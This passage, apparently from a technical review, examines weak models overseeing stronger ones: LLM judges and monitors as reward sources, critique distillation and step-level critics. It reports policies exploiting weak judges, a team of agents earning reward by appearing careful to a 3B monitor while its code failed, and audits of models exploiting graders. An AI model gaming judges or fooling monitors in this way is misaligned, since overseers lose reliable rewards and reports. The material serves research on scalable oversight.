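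OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so "weak" here refers to its accuracy. It agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria, compared with 92.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. It wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 per cent. If the answers met 30 per cent of the criteria, it would have credited about 15 per cent of the unmet ones and rejected about 23 per cent of the met ones. Its *J* would then be about 0.63, close to that of the 81 per cent judge in *VerifyBench*.

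Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did so well as the judge in Plesner and colleagues' coding experiment, was the worst candidate here, so a good judge for one kind of task can evidently be a bad one for another. It agreed with the panel on only 61.9 per cent of medical criteria, mostly because it marked too many as met.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

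The 65 per cent figure leaves out older credits, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the policy's reward was undeserved. It can also rise even if exploitation does not, because once the policy stops improving, few new credits are deserved and the judge's chance errors make up a larger share of the new credits. However, a separate test suggests that the damage was real. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200. It had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

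Under the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed similar rises of about 25 percentage points. Over this range, the quality of the judge seems to have mattered more than the gap between the judge and the policy.

The judge also made familiar kinds of mistakes. In roughly a third of them, it gave credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, such as one that listed a drug's side effects but left out the required advice on when to see a doctor. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied. In most of the rest, it accepted too loose a match, such as an answer on the right topic that made the wrong claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions, so a second judge of this type might miss many of the same faults.

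#### A sign that training has stopped helping

A developer who depends on a weak judge usually has no panel of better ones. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that uses only the policy. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

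The logarithms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. Under the weak judge, Δ stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no reason to stop training early.

This check can show that the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. With the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and the answers became longer and contained more false claims. The mismatch appeared in all four settings, though each had only one training run.

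### Mistakes that get harder to find

A judge's detection rate can also fall because the policy has become better at the task. The drop from 68 to 17 per cent that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 15 models attempt about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers without a reference answer. They did not train any of the models, so the drop is the difference between judging a weak model's answers and judging a strong model's, not a change measured as one policy improved.

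Zhou and colleagues found that the difficulty of a problem mainly affected whether judges recognised correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. So even if strong models make their mistakes on harder problems, that doesn't explain why judges miss them. The mistakes themselves must be more convincing, presumably because the reasoning around them is mostly sound.

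A better judge doesn't always help. When the researchers used judges to discard bad answers from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved the results much. Weak models benefited more. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B shrank by 75.7 per cent.

If the same thing happens during training, learning from a weak judge could stall even if the policy never found anything to exploit.

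### A 3B monitor and a team of 8B agents

In a Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B agents to write short Python programs. The agents discussed each problem for up to eight turns, in a channel that their instructions described as private, until one of them submitted code. The monitor, Llama-3.2-3B, read the discussion and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which was the only reward. Park also ran the real tests and logged the results without using them in training, so the monitor's scores can be compared with whether the code passed.

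Park compared three ways of dividing the reward. Under a shared reward, every agent receives the team's full score. Under counterfactual credit, agent *i* receives only the difference that its own contribution made:

$$r_i = r - \tilde{r}^{(i)}$$

Here *r* is the team's score, and the second term is the score after the agent's contribution has been replaced with a fresh sample. If the team scores 0.8 and the replacement lowers this to 0.7, the agent's credit is 0.1. The third method asks the monitor to grade each agent separately. After 240 steps, the averages over five runs on 50 held-out problems were:

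| Training | Monitor's score | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The gap is large because the monitor scored failing programs almost as high as passing ones, with averages of 0.61 and 0.73. It gave 0.8 to one program that failed every test, and its explanation praised the team's discussion and understanding of the mathematics. With such a monitor, a team that gets better at appearing careful can get a higher reward than one that fixes its code.

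In the same data, failing programs that scored at least 0.5 made up 40.5 per cent of all results, and passing programs that scored below 0.5 made up 1.3 per cent. About half of the programs passed, so flagging every program that scored below 0.5 would give a detection rate of about 19 per cent and a false-alarm rate of just under 3 per cent, which makes *J* only about 0.16.

The small gap under counterfactual credit looks better than it is. A monitor that gave every program 0.6 would have a gap of zero for a team that passes 60 per cent of the time, although its scores would contain no information. Using the average scores for passing and failing code, a team with pass rate *p* should have a gap of

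$$0.61(1 - p) + 0.73p - p = 0.61 - 0.88p$$

This is 0.17 at a pass rate of 0.50 and 0.08 at 0.60, so the higher pass rate alone accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.22 difference between shared reward and counterfactual credit. The rest must come from what the teams wrote and how the monitor reacted to it.

Park's explanation is that counterfactual credit ties the reward to an agent's real effect. Counterfactual credit does remove praise that the team would have received anyway. If all three agents write polite reviews, replacing one polite review with another changes nothing, so politeness earns no credit. But two problems make the reason for the result less clear than the result itself. An agent could still earn credit for a flourish that impresses the monitor. Park also describes the credit as multiplying the team's advantage. Taken literally, this would reinforce an agent for making a poor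 attempt even worse, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

The difference in true pass rates (0.60 against 0.50) could be chance, since the standard errors are 0.03 and 0.06. The difference in gaps is less likely to be chance. Park writes that the effect grew with training, but between steps 120 and 240 the gap fell by about the same amount under counterfactual credit (from 0.10 to 0.03) and separate grades (from 0.31 to 0.25).

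It is also uncertain whether any of the methods made the agents better programmers. The share of training problems solved rose by 0.15 under the shared reward and 0.13 under counterfactual credit. But performance on held-out problems did not rise in the second half of training, and Park gives no held-out score for the untrained team. The project used only one pair of models and one type of task, so it can't show how the gap changes as the agents become stronger than their monitor.

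### Choosing among attempts

A developer can also leave the strong agent's weights unchanged and use the weaker model only to pick the best of several attempts. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, did this on nine agent tasks, including online shopping, household chores and text games. They let an 8-billion-parameter agent explore three of the tasks and recorded, for each point it reached, how well it eventually did from there. They then trained a reward model to predict those results.

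The reward model also helped an agent with 70 billion parameters. This agent scored 62.4 on average when it made a single attempt, always taking the most likely next token, and 74.9 when the reward model chose among five attempts. The gain was 12.6 points before rounding, compared with 8.8 for the 8B agent. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models benefit less from a judge, but their judges had no special training for the job, whereas this reward model had learned from real outcomes. The larger agent's five attempts may also have been more likely to include a very good one.

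Learning from outcomes seems to have been essential. When an ordinary 8B language model chose among the smaller agent's attempts, the average score was 52.1, slightly below the 52.7 for a single attempt. Much of the large agent's gain also came from the three tasks that the reward model had trained on, where its scores rose by an average of 19 points, compared with 8 points on the other six. *AgentRM* is good evidence that experience gathered by a weak agent can help a strong one, but the environment determined whether an attempt succeeded, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

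Choosing is gentler than training because it can't make a flaw in the scoring much more common. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 exploits such a flaw and always gets the highest score. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

With five attempts per task, the exploit wins on about one task in 200. The agent does not change between tasks, so the chance of the exploit stays at one in 1,000 per attempt. In training, by contrast, each win makes the exploit more likely in later attempts. If its odds doubled at regular intervals, it would appear in about half of all attempts after ten doublings.

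A useless judge also does less harm when it only chooses among attempts, because on average its choice is no worse than a random one. The judge's measured error rates should also stay roughly valid as long as the agent and its tasks stay the same. Even a judge as poor as Park's monitor would help slightly, because discarding every program it scored below 0.5 would raise the share that pass from about 50 to 55 per cent.

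This gentler method requires the developer to run five attempts on every task, indefinitely, and the result can never be better than the best of them. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. On a planning task, Xia and colleagues' main reward model kept helping as the number of attempts grew, but an alternative version began to choose worse when there were too many. Training the agent on the chosen attempts would remove the need to run several each time, but over several rounds it would bring back the feedback that choosing avoids.

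No experiment here compares using a judge to choose with using it to train, while keeping the judge and agent the same. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning an agent on one task improved only that task, while fine-tuning the reward model on one task mostly helped on other tasks too. They did not use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning.

### Training agents on long tasks

Neither Park's experiment nor *AgentRM* trains a command-line agent on a monitor's verdicts about whole runs. Park's agents only talked and submitted code, and the agents in *AgentRM* did not learn from the scores. Researchers had trained agents by reinforcement learning, as in *SmartSnap*, but Gupta and Joshi, who searched the literature up to September 2026, found no study of how errors in an agent's reward affect what the agent learns. They add that their search may have missed work that uses other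 terms.

The evidence they did find comes from audits. In one, an automated search found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In another, 13 frontier models exploited the graders of tool-use tasks at rates between 0 and 22.3 per cent. Repairing the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without making the agents less successful.

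These audits mostly tested scripts and test suites, not weaker models acting as monitors. They show that agents' rewards contain flaws and how often existing models exploit them, but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit them. Park's project, which is not among the 58 studies, covers a small part of that question. A fuller study would log true outcomes in the same way, but for agents that use a computer over long runs. It would also measure the monitor's error rates on the policy's own work at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend for all research of this kind.

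## Weak critiques instead of weak verdicts

A weak model that supplies the reward has to judge how good each answer is, and the policy learns from wrong scores as readily as from right ones. Giving written feedback on an answer, called a critique, may be easier for the weak model. The critique only has to suggest a useful direction to the stronger model, which can ignore it.

Suppose a strong model writes a function that sorts dates, and a weak model comments that the function might fail on leap years. The weak model doesn't need to know whether this is true. If the function does fail, the strong model can probably fix it, and if it doesn't, the strong model can leave it alone. But a weak grader with the same suspicion about a correct function would give it a low score, and training would discourage correct code.

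In practice, strong models sometimes follow bad advice. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *g* the share of wrong answers that a critique helps to correct, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The share of right answers after revision is

$$a' = a(1 - b) + (1 - a)g$$

With *g* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, a model that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69 per cent, but a model that starts at 90 per cent falls to 88.5 per cent. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for the critic to correct and more right answers for it to spoil. A critic that helps today's model could therefore harm a stronger successor, even if *g* and *b* stay the same.

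### Answers, critiques and revisions

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested this idea without any training. The strong model answers a question, the weak model reads both and writes a critique, and the strong model revises its answer after reading the critique. They ran up to 16 of these sequences, which they call chains, for each question.

In one pair, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In the other pair, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics contest.

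On the first attempt, critiques raised the IFEval score from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent. The AIME score rose from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a difference of two problems, and the GPQA score rose from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent, or about three questions. Only the IFEval gain is clearly more than chance. The critic solved just 40 per cent of the AIME problems itself, yet its critiques did not lower the score overall.

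The gains look larger when a question counts as solved if any of 16 final answers is right. By that measure, critiques raised the GPQA score from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent. But the measure rewards variety as well as accuracy. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in 16 tries on 99 per cent of questions. A critique could therefore raise the score just by making the strong model's answers more varied, and a user would still have to know which of the 16 to trust.

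### How much of the gain comes from revising

Jin and colleagues also compared good and bad critiques. For each question they took one critique from the existing chains and gave it to the strong model along with each of its first answers. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the opposite, where such critiques existed. The scores, in per cent, were:

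| Critique | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 83.8 |
| Written for each answer | 72.1 | 90.8 | 52.0 | 90.4 |
| Best | 73.8 | 90.9 | 51.5 | 92.4 |
| Random | 71.3 | 88.5 | 52.0 | 87.4 |
| Worst | 68.3 | 88.0 | 51.5 | 83.3 |

On GPQA with 16 attempts, the best critiques did 9 points better than the worst. Jin and colleagues suggest that a good critique carries over from one answer to another because it points out a common error or a more reliable approach. A simpler possibility is that some critiques named an option, such as "the answer should be B", which would help every attempt if B is right and hurt every attempt if it isn't.

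The IFEval results suggest that much of the gain depended little on what the critiques said. On the first attempt, even the worst critiques produced 6.7 points of the 10.5-point gain. A model that has missed an instruction to keep its answer under 100 words may only need a reason to reread the instructions. However, many questions probably had no critique that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the paper doesn't explain what the researchers used instead, so the "worst" group may include many ordinary critiques.

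Jin and colleagues don't report the obvious control, in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique or after a fixed sentence such as "check your work". Their comparison with the strong model alone also gives the chain more compute, since each chain includes two answers from the strong model. Two independent attempts by the strong model solved 68.0 per cent of IFEval, less than one chain with a critique, but 81.7 per cent of AIME, more than one chain. This second comparison favours the independent attempts, because it assumes that someone can pick out the right one.

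In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter model. Their self-teaching method did worse when they replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the learner's answer was correct. The content of a critique can therefore matter a great deal, at least when a much stronger model writes it. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the coding agents they tested also improved when criticising themselves, so some of the benefit evidently doesn't require a second model.

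None of this compares a weak model's critiques with the same model's verdicts. Jin and colleagues argue that criticising is easier than judging, which is plausible, but they didn't train Phi-4 on Phi-4-mini's grades of the answers.

### Teaching a model to do without the critique

Jin and colleagues try to build the critic's effect into the strong model's weights, so that a developer doesn't have to run the critic every time someone uses the model. They call their method on-policy critique distillation, where distillation means training one model to match another's predictions.

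At the start of each round, the strong model writes eight answers to every training question, and the weak model criticises each one. The strong model revises its answers, and a filter selects which critiques to keep. The teacher is then the strong model given the critique, and the student is the same model without it. There is reason to expect this to work because, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a model can sometimes judge a piece of text better than it can write one unaided.

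Both versions read the student's original answer *y*, and at each token the method compares their predictions for what comes next:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(p(\cdot \mid \text{question}, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \text{question, critique}, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.8 and "unless" 0.2, while the teacher, whose input notes that a condition is missing, gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and training reduces it by making "unless" more likely. The feedback is much more detailed than a single reward because it covers every token of the answer.

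Rewarding good revisions alone wouldn't be enough. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with a critique improved the revised answer but hardly changed the first. It also seems to matter that the student learns from its own text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training on the teacher's text instead worked substantially worse.

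After each round of training, the improved model writes new answers, which contain different mistakes, and the weak model criticises those. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found that a critic whose weights stay fixed becomes less useful as the agent it advises improves. Early mistakes are coarse and later ones subtle, so they train the critic along with the agent and reward it for the improvement its critiques cause. Their reward is

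$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + \eta}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + \eta}$$

where *s* is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and η is a small constant. Leaving η aside, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic about 0.69 and one from 0.10 to 0.15 only 0.06, which encourages it to look for the last faults in nearly perfect work. With a 4-billion-parameter agent and a critic of the same size, this raised the score on the WebShop shopping tasks from 82.4 to 90.0. Jin and colleagues' method renews the critiques but not the critic, so it may still run into this problem. Li and colleagues' solution needs the true score, both to reward the critic and as part of what the critic reads.

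### Results after training

For instruction following, Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned Phi-4-mini on 2,500 examples and then used its critiques to train Phi-4 on another 2,500. For science questions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 questions from GPQA, and the researchers tested the result on 121 others. The average accuracy over eight answers per question was:

| Test | Before training | Best during training | At the end |
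|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPQA questions | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The improvement on IFEval is fairly convincing but uneven. The score reached 68.1 per cent after 8 steps, fell to 64.8 by step 14 and then recovered. On GPQA, the paper's headline figure is the best of ten rounds, selected using the same questions on which the score is reported. All ten rounds scored above the starting point, by 2.3 points on average, so there was probably some real gain, but most of it had disappeared by the last round.

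The IFEval scores also allow a rough comparison between the gain from critiques before training and the gain the model kept without them afterwards. Critiques had raised the frozen model's first-attempt score by 10.5 points, and training raised its score without critiques by 7.1, about two-thirds as much. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) found that these two quantities are closely related. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with five kinds of help for the teacher, such as error messages or another attempt's solution, and included a control with no help. The teacher's initial advantage over the student predicted the student's final improvement almost perfectly, with about 1.5 points of improvement for each point of advantage. For a second model, Olmo-3-7B, it was about 0.66 points.

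If the same rule holds for weak critiques, a developer could estimate a critic's benefit before any training. That would be a much more direct test than a detection rate, since it measures how much the critiques help the model that will learn from them. But He and colleagues didn't study weak critics, and the slope differs between models, so the developer would need at least one or two completed training runs to find it. The IFEval figures can't test the rule, because they are a single case and Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the critic between the two measurements.

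### A filter that needs the right answers

The most serious objection to critique distillation is that its filter depends on someone knowing the correct answer. The filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful as guidance, according to a rubric, and the strong model's revised answer is correct.

Jin and colleagues present critiques as a solution for tasks on which weak supervisors can't provide reliable labels, but their filter relies on reliable labels. A developer who has them could use them to reward the strong model directly, with a standard algorithm such as GRPO, and might get better results. The paper reports no such run. It also reports no run without the correctness check, and none in which the weak model does the filtering, so we can't tell how much the right answers contributed.

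The filter's correctness check requires the revised answer to be right but doesn't require the original to be wrong, so a critique can pass when the strong model simply kept a correct answer. In that case, only the rubric can filter out a critique that had no effect.

A filter might not be essential where the average critique does more good than harm, and unfiltered critiques already helped on IFEval before any training. That argument is weaker for GPQA, where the average critique achieved very little. One could also filter critiques on easy questions with known answers and hope that the student improves on hard ones too, but the paper didn't test this.

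*Opera* filters critiques without depending on right answers. Its critic reviews a coding agent at intervals and after events such as a repeated command or a claim to have finished. Each critique has to cite evidence from the run and state in advance what would show that the problem is solved. A separate check rejects the critique before the agent sees it if the evidence doesn't support it or the correction isn't needed. Later, the system records whether the agent tried to follow the advice and, separately, whether the original problem disappeared. These results can differ, because an agent can add the exact line of code a critic suggested and still fail the test.

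With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, this raised the share of solved tasks by up to 15 percentage points across four agents and three sets of tasks. Mei and colleagues report that weaker critics also helped most agents. But the check is itself a judgement by a language model, so a weak overseer would again need to be good at telling sound advice from unsound. Advice also could not make up for missing ability. The smallest agent, with 9 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks in the hardest set, with or without a critic.

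### Written feedback on tool use

Feedback on a long run can explain which step went wrong and why. *Opera* offers good evidence that such feedback is useful for training. Mei and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter model either to criticise a 9-billion-parameter agent's work or to do the tasks itself, then fine-tuned the smaller agent on successful runs from each source. On unfamiliar software projects, the agent's success rate rose from 28.7 per cent to 38.9 per cent after training on the criticised runs and to 39.5 per cent after training on the larger model's own runs. On separate command-line tasks, the criticised runs raised it slightly, from 23.6 per cent to 25.8 per cent, while the larger model's runs lowered it to 7.9 per cent. The probable reason is that the agent had written every action in the criticised runs itself, so training on them changed it less.

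In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used written feedback to repair an unstable training process. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to call tools over several turns of a conversation. Reinforcement learning alone reduced both models' success rates to almost zero. The models still had the ability to use tools, but training had made certain formatting markers, such as those that open a tool call or end a turn, so likely that the output eventually contained little else.

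Their remedy, process reflection supervision, alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written analyses of the agent's own runs. In one example, a user asks the agent to post a message on Twitter but gives no password. The agent tries to post anyway, guesses a username and password, and tries again. The analysis explains that the agent should have asked for the login details before calling any tool. The critic is also instructed to write several similar situations with the correct tool calls, and one that looks similar but needs a different solution. The agent learns to write these analyses itself, and also trains on the correct solutions to tasks it failed in every attempt.

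| Training | 1.5B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Alternating with correct solutions | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Alternating with correct solutions and written analyses | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Most of the recovery came from the correct solutions. Adding the analyses raised one model's score by almost 6 points and lowered the other's by almost 4, so the results don't show that written feedback is reliably useful here. On a different benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse after this training than before it, although the drop was smaller with the analyses than with correct solutions alone.

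The critic, GPT-5 mini, was far more capable than either policy, and Hao and colleagues showed it the correct sequence of tool calls. The experiment is therefore about how a small model can learn from a well-informed teacher, which is the reverse of the weak-to-strong problem.

### Step-level feedback in RLAnything

Feedback on individual steps can also become part of the reward. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads each step of an agent's run, writes out its reasoning, and ends with +1 if the step helps or −1 if it contains an error or makes no progress. It does this three times per step, and the average joins the result of the whole run:

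$$R_{\text{step}} = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_j$$

Here *O* is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one. In a failed run, a step the critic approves all three times gets a reward of 0, and a step it rejects all three times gets −2. The algorithm compares each step with the same-numbered step in other attempts at the task, so a good step in a failed run is penalized less than a bad one.

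The feedback described so far consists of verdicts, but the critic's written reasons also reach the agent, through changes to the tasks. If the agent succeeds in less than 20 per cent of its attempts at a task, another model reads a summary of the critic's comments and makes the task easier, for instance by adding a tip about a mistake the agent keeps making. If the agent succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time, the task becomes harder.

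The critic also learns, and is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the step's combined score. On household tasks in AlfWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 39.0 to 51.1 per cent with a fixed critic, to 55.6 when the critic also learned, and to 60.2 when the tasks adapted as well.

Wang and colleagues prove a result about when such a critic is informative, and it turns out to be a condition on Youden's index. Let *J* be the rate at which the critic rejects steps from failed runs minus the rate at which it rejects steps from successful ones. If *J* is positive, the average of enough verdicts will almost always rank a step from a successful run above one from a failed run. With *m* verdicts per step, the probability of a correct ranking is at least

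$$1 - e^{-mJ^2/4}$$

For a weak critic with a *J* of 0.2, this guarantees a correct ranking 90 per cent of the time only after about 230 verdicts. The guarantee is conservative, so fewer would probably be enough. But it holds only if the verdicts are independent, and Mahmud's circuit reviewers mostly repeated the same verdict when he asked them again.

In one experiment in *RLAnything*, the agent learned more from the trained critic's step scores alone than from the true outcomes. The critic had learned from those outcomes, however, so the result does not show that training can do without right answers. No critic in the paper was weaker than its agent. In AlfWorld, the critic had 14 billion parameters and the agent had 7 billion. For computer tasks, both started as the same 8-billion-parameter model.

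### Advice to a hostile agent

The strong models in all these experiments were trying to do the task. This matters more for critiques than for verdicts. A monitor can block a command whether or not the agent agrees, and a low reward changes the policy's weights either way. A critique helps only if the strong model makes good use of it. Weak critiques are attractive because the strong model can ignore bad advice, but it can also ignore good advice, and a model that is working against its overseers has no reason to use it.

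Critique distillation depends at every stage on the strong model using the critiques. The teacher is the strong model reading a critique, and the student is the same model without it, so if the critique doesn't change the model's predictions, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. The filter could discard critiques that led to wrong answers, but only on questions where someone already knows the right answer. On other questions, the overseer would have to judge whether the revised work was better, which is the kind of verdict that critiques were meant to avoid.

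A critique can still be useful against a hostile agent if someone other than the agent reads it. McAleese and colleagues studied critiques that went to human reviewers, who wanted to find the bugs and could act on good advice without the cooperation of the code's author.
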